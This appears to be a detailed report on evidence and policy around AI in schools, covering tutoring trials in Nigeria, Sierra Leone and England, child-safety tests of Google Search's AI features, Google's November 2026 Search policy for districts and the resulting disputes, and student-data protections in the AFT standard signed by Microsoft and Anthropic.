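The World Bank tested Microsoft's Copilot in an after-school English programme in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. The Mastercard Foundation provided funding, so this trial is more independent of Microsoft than the other two are of Google. About 800 students attended, according to allAfrica. They were typically 15 and came from nine public schools. The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Students worked in pairs, starting from a prompt their teacher gave them, while the teacher walked around and kept them on task.

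*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) compared students who won a place in the programme by lottery with applicants who didn't. At the end of the programme, the winners scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the regular end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the sessions had. The exam result is encouraging because the researchers didn't design the exam around their lessons.

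But students who attended every session got 18 extra hours of English, and that time may explain some of the gain. A fairer test of Copilot would give the other students 18 hours with a teacher and no AI. Only volunteers could take part, and stronger students gained more, as in Sierra Leone.

The reports on the two African trials convert the gains into years of schooling, 1.2 to 1.7 years in Sierra Leone and 1.5 to 2 in Nigeria. The figures are large partly because students in poorer countries often make little progress in a normal year, so American students shouldn't be expected to gain two years in six weeks.

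Microsoft researchers also worked with Cambridge University Press & Assessment on a study less favourable to AI, *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*. Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues recruited 405 students aged 14 and 15 from seven English schools in 2024 and analysed results from 344. Each student studied two history passages for 10 to 15 minutes each. They used a chatbot for one and took notes on the other, either with or without the chatbot.

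Three days later, students understood and remembered more of the passage they had taken notes on, whether or not they had also used the chatbot. Yet most preferred the chatbot to taking notes and thought it had helped them more. Students' opinions are therefore a poor measure of whether an assistant helps them learn.

The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than today's models, and it wasn't Copilot. No group just read the passages, so the study can't show whether the chatbot was better or worse than no help. It does suggest that students who use AI to study should still take their own notes. Microsoft seems to accept part of this. In *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, Keierleber reports that Justin Spelhaug, who leads the company's work with schools, said casual use of AI without teacher oversight can hold students back.

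### Do tools for teachers help their students?

Walker and colleagues don't name Claude in their summaries of the 52 studies. Anthropic's planned study in Detroit is about teachers' wellbeing and practice. The closest evidence on Claude for Teachers comes from trials of other tools that teachers use.

One of these gave a chatbot based on GPT-4o to teachers in Türkiye for a semester, to help with planning, marking and administration. The study involved 193 teachers and 2,816 students in grades 5 to 12. Average exam scores didn't change, but students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them that their teachers were using AI. Scores fell among students of the weaker teachers. Most teachers had used the chatbot to produce class materials, which they changed very little. Tools such as Claude for Teachers and Microsoft's Teach could carry the same risk, even if their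 lesson plans match state standards.

Teachers may still save time. In a trial with 259 science teachers in England, ChatGPT cut lesson preparation by 25 minutes a week without any measurable loss of quality. Teachers in Northern Ireland reported saving far more with Gemini, ten hours a week, but the English figure covers only lesson preparation.

A trial with 369 American maths and science teachers also tested TeachFX, one of the tools that connect to Claude for Teachers. TeachFX's automated feedback led them to ask 20% more questions that probed students' thinking, but had no clear effect on how much students talked or how well they reasoned.

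### Google Search and the 180 homework assignments

Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) tests two AI features that children can come across whenever they search. AI Overview is the summary above the search results, and AI Mode is Search's chatbot. Between 19 May and 1 July 2026, researchers ran more than 2,600 tests on accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. They gave AI Mode 180 assignments, half maths problem sets and half humanities essays, and it completed every one.

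Google Search also failed in all five severe-harm categories that the researchers tested: suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation (including deepfakes), disordered eating, access to dangerous substances, and reinforcing delusions. When a message called for a helpline or medical referral, AI Overview gave one 58% of the time and AI Mode 77%, both below the researchers' minimum of 95%. The failing grade covers both features, although AI Mode did much better than AI Overview and reached 96% on messages about suicide. Common Sense Media rated Search an "unacceptable risk", its worst rating.

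These tests indicate that a student who wants AI Mode to do an assignment can get it done, but they don't measure how many students ask or how much less they learn if they do. The 180 assignments may include repeats, because the researchers added up tests from different accounts, and a complete answer may still be wrong. The researchers used family accounts, not school accounts. They also chose many prompts to look for danger, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary searches.

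Google said that the prompts didn't reflect typical use and that it couldn't reproduce many of the results, according to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists*. It also told PBS News that it couldn't verify many of the responses. The objection about typical use is reasonable for some of the safety prompts but not for the homework test, since a student in a hurry might well upload a worksheet.

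The second objection is harder to judge because Google's answers vary. When the researchers repeated identical history questions, 43% of the answers differed in important ways. A harmful answer can therefore be genuine even if Google can't reproduce it. But one shocking example doesn't show what Search usually does, so the overall rates are better evidence. Google told the researchers that it had changed some responses, but they hadn't checked those changes before publishing.

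Gemini for schools got a slightly better rating, "high risk". Common Sense Media (2026) thought Guided Learning showed promise but found that students could easily switch back to ordinary Gemini. Torney adds in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that Gemini will write full essays when asked. According to LA School Report, Google said in November that Guided Learning would become the default in the school version of Search, so that students don't get quick answers. The tests took place before that change.

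### From a supervised lesson to a school laptop

In the trials closest to the companies' products, adults controlled much of how students used AI, whereas a student with a school laptop at home has far more freedom.

| Setting | Who decides when to use AI | What adults do |
|---|---|---|
| British tutoring trial (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*) | The platform, after a wrong answer | Check every message |
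| Sierra Leone (*Teaching with Gemini*) | The teacher | Plan and lead the lesson |
| Nigeria (De Simone and colleagues) | The programme, up to twice a week | Provide the first prompt and keep students on task |
| School laptop at home | The student | Often nothing |

The biggest difference may be study time. Contractor and Reyes distinguish how much students learn per minute from how many minutes they study. Suppose an assistant helps a student learn 25% more per minute but also cuts homework time from 40 minutes to 10. The student then learns as much as they would have in 12.5 minutes without AI, less than a third of what they would have learned in 40. A trial in which everyone studies for the same time can't detect this loss.

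In a study of 85 Brazilian undergraduates, those who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, while those who worked without AI spent 5.8 hours. The ChatGPT users did worse on a surprise test 45 days later.

American data from ALEKS, an online maths platform, suggest a similar problem. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on written problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. On later supervised tests, their odds of solving the written problems fell by about 25% compared with the graph problems. A student who would otherwise have had a 75% chance of solving a problem would then have a chance of about 69%. The researchers couldn't see who had used AI, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

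Students may also ignore a study mode altogether. *Teaching with Gemini* notes that often only about 5% of people take up a new educational tool voluntarily. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students in the Gemini classes used it for at least the planned 12 hours, but their teachers had put it in the timetable.

The trials therefore give teachers a good reason to try Guided Learning, or perhaps Microsoft's Study and Learn, in a planned lesson. But they are weak evidence that students will learn more just because a district turns on Gemini or Copilot. Assigning a study mode, or locking students into it, makes school use more like the trials, though students can still get answers on their phones.

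## School AI bans and Google's rule on Search

Google lets school districts turn off Gemini, but in November 2026 it said it would not offer them a version of Search without AI. By then, the two largest US districts had suspended much or all student use of generative AI. The dispute has since reached Congress and a federal court. By early December, no large district appeared to have left Google over its AI.

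### What Google changed in August

On 10 August 2026, as American students were returning to school, Google began showing the Gemini tab in Classroom to students of all ages. Google (2026) told administrators that the tab was for students who already had access to its AI tools. This seems to conflict with the Associated Press's report that Google had turned on Gemini for many K-12 students (*As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI*, ABC News, 2026). Torney, who assesses AI products at Common Sense Media, also said the change was on by default.

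Both accounts are accurate, because the tab depends on two settings and Google changed only the one that controls Gemini in Classroom. In March, Google's help page *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom* listed this feature as available only to users marked as 18 or over, and on by default for them. By August, Google listed it as on by default for all ages.

Google did not change the other setting, which gives students the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook. The tab appears only for students who have at least one of these, so an 11-year-old with neither would not have seen it after 10 August.

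| Gemini app or Gemini Notebook | Gemini in Classroom | What the student saw |
|---|---|---|
| On | The district had never touched the setting | A new Gemini tab |
| On | The district had turned it off for students | No tab |
| Off | Either | No tab |

In the first row, nobody in the district had decided that 11-year-olds should have Gemini inside Classroom. It wasn't available to them until August, so an administrator who left the setting alone hadn't agreed to it. But these children could already open Gemini or Gemini Notebook on its own website. The change put AI they could already use in a more visible place, and it didn't bring AI to districts that had kept both tools off.

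Some districts in the first row may never have chosen either tool. Torney writes that Google didn't follow through on its 2025 plan to turn on the Gemini app by default, so districts with the app had presumably turned it on themselves. But Gemini Notebook had been on by default since August 2025, when it was still called NotebookLM. A district that changed nothing in either year could therefore have gotten the new tab.

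Many administrators were annoyed about how they found out about the change, and several told the New York Times that they learned of it only afterwards. SmarterArticles' *Google Gemini in Classrooms* (2026) quotes Derek Moore, chief technology officer of the Palo Alto school district in California: "It feels like we're the last to know." James O'Hagan, who runs digital services for a Wisconsin district, said the default should be to require permission.

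Google said that announcing the plan in June had given schools time to prepare and that they could turn Gemini off at any time, according to Education Week. But most of that time fell in the summer holidays, and the notice detailing the settings came out on 4 August, six days before the change.

### New York and Los Angeles pause student AI

In early September, New York City and Los Angeles announced one-year moratoriums on student use of generative AI. Both announcements came on the same day, according to Ross (2026), a former teacher-technology leader in Los Angeles County, in the newsletter *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* New York's moratorium covers only elementary and middle schools, so high school students can still use AI if their school allows it. Los Angeles bars students in every grade from using AI on school devices. Both districts said they would use the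 year to write AI policies.

The moratoriums came weeks after Google's change, but they may have had other causes. A backlash against technology in schools had begun with phones and screen time before it spread to AI, and many people worry that students let AI do their thinking.

A ban on AI on school devices can't stop students from using it on their own. In the NORC survey, most teenagers who found an AI tool blocked at school had turned to a personal device. The moratoriums may therefore reduce AI use more in lessons than for homework.

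Both districts also kept Google Search. ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026) reports that Jack Kelanic, the Los Angeles district's chief information officer, told a school board committee that the district had turned off AI Mode, Search's chatbot, on students' devices at the start of the school year. AI Overview stayed on until mid-November. Until then, a student who wasn't allowed to ask a chatbot about the causes of the First World War could still type the question into Search and read an AI-written answer.

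### Google's November policy

On Monday 2 November, Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, told reporters that a school that wanted to turn AI off could choose "to not have Search on at all", according to LA School Report. The next day Google published its new policy in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026). Under the policy, Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Search will be off for K-12 student accounts until an administrator turns them on. Google is also adding Guided Learning to Search and to Classroom assignments.

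Some journalists took this to mean that schools had to accept Gemini to keep Search. On 3 November, McNeal (2026) wrote in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* that schools that restricted Google's AI tools, including Gemini, would lose Search. Mills (2026) made the same claim two days later in *Google Gemini Schools Opt-Out Now Blocks Search Access*.

By then Google had corrected it, explaining in a post on X on 3 November that administrators could enable Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search separately. Google told Ars Technica that this was a clarification and not a change of policy, according to *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026), an article by a local news site in New York State. A school can therefore keep Search without Gemini, but Search will still include AI. The table shows what districts will be able to control.

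| Product or feature | Can a district turn it off by itself? | K-12 default under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Yes | Off |
| Gemini Notebook | Yes | Off |
| Gemini in Classroom | Yes | Off |
| Search | Yes, but AI Overview and AI Mode go with it | Off |
| AI Overview | No, only by turning off Search | Comes with Search |
| AI Mode | No, only by turning off Search | Comes with Search |

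Districts that turn on Search will choose between two versions. One is much like the consumer version, with AI Overview and an AI chat, according to a report quoted in *Google Ties Search in Schools to Gemini* (Tsai, 2026), a blog post that collects reactions. The other, which will be the default, uses Guided Learning, which Ross says replaces the open-ended chat. It isn't clear whether students who use the default version will still see AI Overview on ordinary searches.

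Google planned to test Guided Learning in Search with a small number of American schools from late November and to introduce the new controls in early 2027. Most districts will therefore have to choose between the two versions with little independent evidence about either. The policy covers only school-managed accounts, so students can still use Search on a personal account at home. Classroom, Docs and Drive aren't affected.

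An administrator can already turn Search off. Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* says a service called "Search and Assistant" controls access to it. The default is new, and it will probably affect Search very differently from Gemini.

A default of "off" can keep Gemini out of a school for years, but for Search it mostly forces a quick decision. Suppose a busy administrator ignores all of Google's notices in January, and both services are turned off. Perhaps a few teachers ask about Gemini. But on the first morning, students in every research lesson see a message that Search isn't available. The administrator has to act that morning, and the quickest solution is to turn Search on, with its AI.

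If Google lets districts control Search for separate groups of students, as it does with Gemini, New York could follow its moratorium by turning Search on for high schools and leaving it off for younger students. The younger students would then need another search engine. This wouldn't work in Los Angeles because its moratorium covers every grade.

### Districts block the AI themselves

Los Angeles found another way to keep Search. *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reported that on 9 November the district was still reviewing Google's announcement. The school board's AI committee discussed the policy on Friday 13 November, and by the following Monday AI Overview had disappeared from students' devices.

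The district, which has half a million students, didn't announce that it had suspended AI Overview. Schools Beyond Screens LA, a parents' group that had spoken at the meeting, asked parents for videos of their children's laptop screens and then got the district to confirm the suspension. The district said the suspension was temporary and was meant to keep what students see "age-appropriate and safe". It didn't explain how it blocked the feature, but it probably used another company's software. *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) also refers to reports of a third-party app.

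Fairfax County in Virginia is among the districts that have developed plug-ins to remove AI summaries from students' search results. It was also one of the first districts to give its staff ChatGPT for Teachers, so it evidently doesn't object to all AI.

Such plug-ins usually find the summary on the results page and hide it. They can stop working when Google redesigns the page, and a district has to install them on every device. Districts want Google to provide a permanent way to hide the summaries, and the Associated Press reports that some are considering dropping Google's products entirely if it doesn't.

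Other districts are considering switching to a different search engine, which would avoid Google's policy. Ross warns that they would have to check whether each alternative has its own AI features, how it handles privacy and whether it works with their other systems.

### Are Search and AI "deeply integrated"?

Phillips gave the New York Times a technical reason for the policy, saying that "Search and AI are deeply integrated." Google has also said that it can't remove AI from its search products.

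Search engines have long used machine learning to interpret questions and rank pages, and their results would be worse without it. The districts want Google only to stop showing students AI-written answers, which is much easier than removing machine learning from Search. Los Angeles and Fairfax have hidden AI Overview without Google's help, and the links below it still work. In May 2024, Google added a "Web" filter to Search that shows only links.

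Google may still have good reasons not to offer schools such a version. It would have to maintain and test a second product as the main one changes, for customers who pay nothing for it. But these reasons don't show that Google can't separate Search from its AI answers. Ross similarly accepts that integration is Google's stated reason, but not that it makes an AI-free option impossible.

NPR's *Why is Google cutting off search from AI-free schools?* (2026) reported that the policy frustrated some parents and educators and left them wondering about Google's motives. Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, thinks it was a response to the moratoriums. She said the timing was "not coincidental" and called the policy a cynical effort to hold districts hostage. Melinda Person, president of New York's state teachers' union, also used the word "hostage". Lila Byock, the founder of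 Schools Beyond Screens, sees the policy as Google's desperate attempt to keep its "stranglehold on public education".

Google says it was responding to schools' requests for more control and to concern that students use AI to avoid schoolwork. The policy partly supports this explanation, since a company that only wanted more children to use its AI wouldn't turn Gemini off by default.

But the Gemini default that Google gave up mattered less than AI in Search. In the Common Sense Media survey, more children had seen AI summaries in search results than had used chatbots. Districts could already turn off Gemini, and those that objected to it most had probably done so. If Google had let schools remove AI from Search, its AI might not have reached many children who never open a chatbot. Google would also have been teaching them to use a kind of search engine it is moving away from. No public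 document shows that Google reasoned this way, but the policy is consistent with it.

### Complaints to Congress, regulators and the courts

Politicians objected within days. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused Google of using its dominance to force AI into schools, according to *Accept AI or Lose Search?* (Sunny K S, 2026). Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused Google of using its search monopoly to coerce schools, Mills reported. On 9 November Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, to demand that it reverse the policy. Markey also objected to Google using its position in education technology to force AI on students, CBS News reported in *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy*.

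House Democrats, including Greg Casar, Becca Balint and Pramila Jayapal, asked the Department of Justice and the FTC to investigate. In their letter, they argue that Google is using its dominance in search to "leap-frog" the many other companies that offer AI tutoring, by putting Guided Learning in front of millions of students. They also object that Google is still refining Guided Learning, and so is experimenting on children at taxpayers' expense.

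On 1 December, parents from eight states filed a class action against Google in a federal court in Marshall, Texas. They want the court to order Google to "eliminate" Gemini from its education products, and are not asking for money. They allege that Google is damaging the education and wellbeing of young people in its pursuit of market share and profit. Google responded that it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms and that it would review the claims.

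| Who | What they want | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Markey | Google to reverse its policy on Search | Google has kept the policy |
| House Democrats | An investigation by the Department of Justice and the FTC | Neither agency appears to have announced one |
| Parents from eight states | A court order to remove Gemini from Google's education products | Filed on 1 December, with no ruling yet |

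The parents are asking for much more than the districts are. Los Angeles wants to decide which AI its students see. If the parents won everything they asked for, no district could choose Gemini for its students, not even districts that have built lessons around it. The court also has to decide whether these parents can represent all other parents, many of whom may be happy with Gemini.

### Is Google's policy illegal tying?

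Making customers take one product to get another isn't always illegal. American courts broadly ask whether there are two separate products, whether the company has market power over the one customers want, whether it forces them to take the other, and whether this harms competition. Much of this test comes from *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision.

Google has clarified that districts can get Search without taking the Gemini chatbot, so it isn't tying those two products together. A claim of tying has to be about Search and the AI answers inside it.

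Whether Search and its AI answers are two products depends mainly on whether customers want them separately, not on how closely they work together. The districts have helped show that customers do by asking for Search without AI and then making it themselves. Google can reply that AI answers are now part of a search engine, as maps and spelling corrections are. If most of its rivals also include AI answers, a court may agree.

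Market power is easier to show. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. That case was about the public at large rather than schools. The judge found a monopoly even though people can change their search engine in minutes, which weakens the argument Google could make that schools can switch just as easily.

The evidence of coercion is strong, since Phillips said plainly that schools can have Search with AI or no Search. The workaround in Los Angeles complicates this a little, because as long as the district can hide AI Overview and Google does nothing about it, Google can say that schools aren't really forced to show it. Google could no longer make that argument if it blocked such tools.

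Harm to competition is the hardest part to prove. In *Jefferson Parish* the Supreme Court reasoned that if a seller makes buyers take something they wouldn't have bought from anyone, no rival loses a sale. Los Angeles is roughly in this position, since it doesn't want Google's or Microsoft's AI for its students.

In a hypothetical group of 100 districts, 70 would use Google's AI in any case and 20 want no AI for students. The other ten would have chosen a rival's tutor, such as Microsoft's Study and Learn, but don't bother because Guided Learning is already in Search. An antitrust tying claim depends on these ten districts, although most of the anger comes from the 20 that want no AI.

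The House Democrats' letter is about these ten, so it makes a better competition argument than most of the others. But nobody has yet shown that such districts exist. The new controls haven't taken effect, and a district that turns on Search can still give its students Copilot or another tutor. Since schools pay nothing for Search or Guided Learning, any harm would have to be fewer or worse rivals rather than higher prices.

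Google would have another defence if a court followed the 2001 Microsoft case. A federal appeals court refused to treat combining Windows with Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser as automatically illegal, because adding features to software can benefit users. It said a court had to weigh the benefits against the harm, and the government then dropped that part of its case. The decision isn't binding in Texas, but a judge there might well find it persuasive.

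On the present evidence, a tying claim would probably fail unless someone can show that Google's rivals are losing schools because of the policy. The agencies could still investigate separately whether the policy helps Google protect its search monopoly. The parents' lawsuit may not depend on tying, since the passages the Associated Press quoted are largely about harm to children. Proving harm to children wouldn't prove harm to competition, or vice versa.

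### Did switching costs keep districts with Google?

Kelanic told the Los Angeles committee, to applause, that the district isn't bound to Google's products if they no longer fit its priorities. A few days later, the district blocked the summary in Google Search and kept the rest. Its students still use Search, although the Associated Press described Los Angeles as the largest district to "sideline" Google.

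This is what one would expect if leaving Google is expensive. This table uses invented costs for the earlier hypothetical district, with 10,000 students and 1,000 staff, if it wanted to get rid of AI Overview.

| Option | What it involves | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hide AI Overview | Install a plug-in or filter on students' devices | $20,000 a year |
| Change search engine | Choose an alternative, set it as the default and block Google Search | A few days of staff time |
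| Leave Google entirely | Buy 10,000 laptops at $300 each and train 1,000 staff for two days at $250 a day, then move every account and file | At least $3.5 million |

It would not make sense for a district to spend $3.5 million to remove a summary that it can hide for $20,000, so Google can frustrate its districts considerably before any of them leaves. Axios journalist Dan Primack, quoted by Tsai, called this "tech capture" because many schools had committed to Chromebooks and Classroom before Google set its terms for AI.

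If many districts accept Google Search with AI in 2027, habit will probably be a better explanation than switching costs, which are low when a district changes only its search engine. Teachers and students know Google Search, and many may prefer it. But the experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that some would come to like a rival if they had to try it, so a district that changed its search engine for a term might find that fewer people minded than it expected.

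It is also too early to conclude that districts are stuck. Google announced its policy in the middle of a school year, and only a month had passed by early December. Districts usually replace laptops and software over several years, so even one that had decided to leave might not have done so yet. Districts' next laptop purchases will be better evidence.

### Whether Microsoft or Anthropic gained

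There is no sign so far that Microsoft or Anthropic has won districts because of the dispute. Microsoft looks like the natural alternative to Google, since it has an office suite, a search engine and a chatbot that stays off for teenagers until an administrator enables it. It also signed the teachers' union's safety standard in September.

But Microsoft began to withdraw its free A1 licence two days after Google announced its policy. Google's software remains free, while a district that switched to Microsoft's would have to pay for student licences if it kept its Chromebooks, and for teacher licences even if it bought Windows laptops.

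Anthropic can't replace the products that districts are unhappy with, because it has no search engine for schools and doesn't give students accounts. But it offers Claude only to teachers, which suits the moratoriums because they restrict students and not staff. A teacher in Los Angeles can still use Claude to plan a lesson if the district approves it. However, a strict moratorium could stop students from using other companies' products that run on Claude, such as the reading tutor Amira.

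OpenAI may benefit more than either of them without doing anything, because a district that blocks Gemini for a year may give some of its students another year to get used to ChatGPT on their phones.

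## Student data and safety terms in school contracts

Microsoft and Anthropic have agreed to limits on their use of student data beyond those in federal law. Both signed the AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools, which the teachers' union AFT drew up with its training academy. As of early December 2026, Google and OpenAI don't appear to have signed. The agreements are legally binding, but a district can enforce the terms only once they are in its own contract. Nobody has published a count of districts that have added them.

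### What federal law requires

FERPA, which Congress passed in 1974, applies to schools that receive federal education money, including nearly all public schools. Parents have a right to see their child's education records, and a school generally needs their written consent to share records that identify the child. Schools rarely ask for consent when they buy software, because they can treat the supplier as a "school official". To qualify, the supplier must do work that school staff would otherwise do, use the records only for that work, and follow the school's instructions on handling them.

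Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* rely on this exception. They make Anthropic a school official and require the customer to promise that it has the authority to appoint one. A district can make that promise, but a teacher who signs up alone usually can't.

FERPA is hard to enforce. The Department of Education can withdraw federal funding from a school that breaks the law, but Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, says it has never done so. The penalty would also hurt the students whose privacy the school failed to protect. Parents can't enforce the law themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that individuals can't sue under FERPA.

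The 1998 Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to companies whose online services are aimed at children under 13, or that know they have users that young. These companies need a parent's consent before they collect a child's personal information. The FTC lets schools consent for parents if the company uses the information only for education. The FTC can seek fines, but in 2023 it suspended a $6 million penalty against Edmodo, a classroom platform, because the company couldn't pay.

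COPPA protects children only until they turn 13, so it matters most for Gemini, which has no minimum age at school. Some states have stricter laws, and Shipman & Goodwin reminded Connecticut districts that their state is one of them. A student's protection therefore depends on where they live.

Congress wrote both laws long before chatbots existed. AFT president Randi Weingarten said FERPA "never envisioned the advent of AI", according to the AFT. FERPA protects education records, which clearly include grades. Lawyers could argue about whether those records also include a message in which a student tells a chatbot about feeling lonely.

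### What the ten principles cover

The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) defines student data as any information directly related to an identifiable student, including prompts, the AI's answers, location, patterns of behaviour and anything an assistant stores between sessions. If it is unclear whether information is student data, the company has to treat it as such. Most of the rules also protect teachers' and administrators' data.

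| Principle | Main requirement | Limit or exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No training | The company can't use student or educator data to train, improve or benchmark AI models | It can use data to detect dangers such as self-harm, grooming or cyberattacks |
| 2. Data minimisation | It collects only what the product needs, with no keystroke logging, biometrics or long-term profiles | A district can approve exceptions in writing; two Microsoft public-speaking tools are exempt |
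| 3. Ownership | The district owns the data and controls deletion; the company can't sell it or use it for advertising | Deletion can take up to 180 days |
| 4. Human oversight | People can review AI decisions; companion-style features are banned | An AI answer can be wrong if the company has reasonable safeguards |
| 5. Accountability | The company reports breaches within 72 hours and gets outside certifications | Microsoft has until the end of 2027 to get one for managing AI |
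| 6. Security | It encrypts data and has outsiders test its defences every year | The academy sees the results only on request |
| 7. Families | It publishes plain-language guides within 90 days | Families and districts can't enforce this |
| 8. Equity | Products are accessible, and the company funds an independent study of how they perform for different groups | Only the academy and the AFT can enforce the study |
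| 9. New features and switching | Districts get notice and control of major changes, and can export data for free | Most new features don't have to start switched off |
| 10. After the contract | The bans on training and selling data are permanent | Other duties can end after two years |

The ban on training covers a student's essay even after the company removes the student's name, and it also covers artificial training data generated from the essay. The safety exception lets the company use student data to improve the filter that detects threats of self-harm, but not the chatbot that helps with essays.

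Companies can still use "telemetry" to improve their products, but not to train generative models. Telemetry is technical data about how people use a product, with identifying details removed. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, warns that anonymous data can sometimes reveal a person. In one example, an AI tool identifies a student by connecting a teacher's notes on dyslexia, an essay about a family fight in Maine and another teacher's letter about a divorce. Essays and letters aren't telemetry under the standard, so the company couldn't use them this way, but a district would find it hard to check what a company counts as telemetry.

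The ban on companions covers features designed to simulate friendship, create emotional dependence or keep students engaged longer than a task requires. A student can still tell an ordinary chatbot about feeling lonely and get a friendly answer. The company would break the rule only if it had designed the product to encourage such conversations.

Some rules depend on teachers to follow them. For example, the standard prohibits AI grading without human review, but it doesn't require companies to build software that prevents it. It only requires the academy to teach educators not to grade this way.

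The rules on breaches also contradict each other. Under principle 9, a former supplier has to report breaches for as long as it holds a district's data, but under principle 10 this duty ends after two years even if the supplier still has the data. A district can avoid the problem by writing the longer period into its contract.

The standard's biggest limit is that it covers only generative AI made and marketed mainly for education. It excludes general-purpose office, search and workplace software, even when schools use it. Microsoft's Teach and its Study and Learn agent should qualify. Copilot Chat inside Word is harder to classify because businesses have it too. Claude for Teachers qualifies when a district signs up, but probably not when a teacher signs up alone, since the standard requires an agreement with an educational institution.

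### How a district gets the terms

A district has to take part in the process, which has four steps.

1. The company signs the agreement with the academy. It then has 90 days to make the protections available to any US district that asks. Microsoft signed on 7 September 2026, so its deadline is 6 December.
2. The district asks for the terms. It can do this at any time, and its teachers don't have to belong to the AFT.
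3. The company adds the terms to the district's licence, privacy agreement or an addendum. The wording can differ if the protection is at least as strong. The company has to work "diligently", but it has no deadline for finishing.
4. The district chooses its settings, such as how long to keep chats and whether the assistant can remember students.

Districts with existing Microsoft contracts "can add" the terms from 1 November without renegotiating or renewing, according to Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*. A district that doesn't ask for the terms keeps its old ones. Several news reports left out the need to ask. Sparks, for example, wrote that the terms would apply to existing contracts from 1 November.

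*Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026), which is based on information from the AFT, states that the standard "automatically applies" to districts that already use Claude for Teachers. *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) also reports that it will apply to existing agreements. But the copy of the National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement that Anthropic signed has the same clause as Microsoft's, under which districts get the protections "upon request".

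Anthropic could make the AFT's account true by offering more than the clause requires, for instance by adding the standard to the terms every district accepts. As of 20 November, its K-12 terms didn't mention the standard. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026) also requires both sides to agree in writing to mid-contract changes to a public district's rights. A district that wants to rely on the standard should therefore ask for it in writing, whichever company it uses.

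### Who can enforce the terms

| Who | What they can do |
|---|---|
| The academy and the AFT | Demand a fix, remove the company from the standard, announce this publicly and go to court |
| A district with the terms in its contract | End the contract if the company doesn't fix a serious breach, and seek damages or a court order |
| A district without them | Rely on its existing contract and the law |
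| Parents, students and individual teachers | Complain to the district or the company, but not enforce the standard themselves |

Before removing a company, the AFT must give it a reasonable time to fix the problem, and it can't remove a company that is working diligently on a solution. In urgent cases, such as when a company is training a model on student data, the AFT or a district can ask a court to stop it immediately.

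The agreement lasts two years unless both sides renew it, and a company can leave earlier with 60 days' notice. If the AFT removes a company, the terms already added to districts' contracts still apply, which gives districts another reason to add them early.

Fortune (2026) reported that districts can seek damages if a company breaks the rules. How much they can recover depends on the rest of their contract, because the standard sets no minimum. Anthropic's K-12 terms limit most claims to $100 or the fees the customer paid in the past year, whichever is more. Claude for Teachers is free, so the limit would be $100.

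If a breach exposed the records of 10,000 students and the district spent $5 per student on letters and support for families, it would spend $50,000 and recover at most $100, unless state law or its own contract overrides the $100 limit. A district could ask Anthropic to raise the limit when it adds the standard. Otherwise, its most useful remedies are a court order and the right to leave, though leaving a free product for teachers puts little financial pressure on the company.

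### Which companies have signed

Microsoft's agreement became public on 9 September, a week after New York and Los Angeles announced their moratoriums on student AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the agreement needed to "have teeth". In July, Anthropic had promised to align its terms with the standard the AFT was developing. Anthropic's agreement took effect on 10 November, the day the AFT (2026) announced it.

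OpenAI said in September that it was discussing an agreement with the union, while Google hadn't said whether it would offer similar protections (Gecker, 2026, *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students*). On 2 December, Keierleber named only Microsoft and Anthropic as having adopted the standard.

Google's terms for schools already include some of the same promises. The table compares those terms with the standard and with Anthropic's ordinary K-12 terms.

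| Subject | AFT standard | Anthropic's K-12 terms | Google's terms and controls for schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on users' data | Banned, except for safety | Banned | Google doesn't train its models on Gemini chats |
| Advertising | No use of data for ads | No use of data for targeted ads | No ads in core services, which include Gemini |
| Notice of a breach | Within 72 hours | Within 48 hours | Promptly, with no limit in hours |
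| Deletion | Up to 180 days after a request | Within 30 days of the contract ending, with some exceptions | Up to 180 days |
| Control of AI features | District can turn educational AI products off | District administrators choose features | District can turn Gemini off, but not the AI in Search alone |

Anthropic's ordinary terms set a shorter deadline on breaches than the standard does, and districts keep that deadline because the standard can't reduce protections they already have. These districts mainly gain control over new features, a permanent ban on training, and an outside organisation that can hold Anthropic to its promises. The rules on companions and student memory add little, because Anthropic doesn't give students accounts.

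If Google signed the standard, districts that use its products would gain a firm deadline for breach notices and a funded study of how its tools perform for different students. But the standard would have done little about their recent complaints. When Google extended the Gemini tab to all ages in August, it gave schools some notice and a way to turn the tab off, which is roughly what principle 9 requires. Search isn't an educational product under the standard, so Google could sign and still refuse to offer schools Search without AI.

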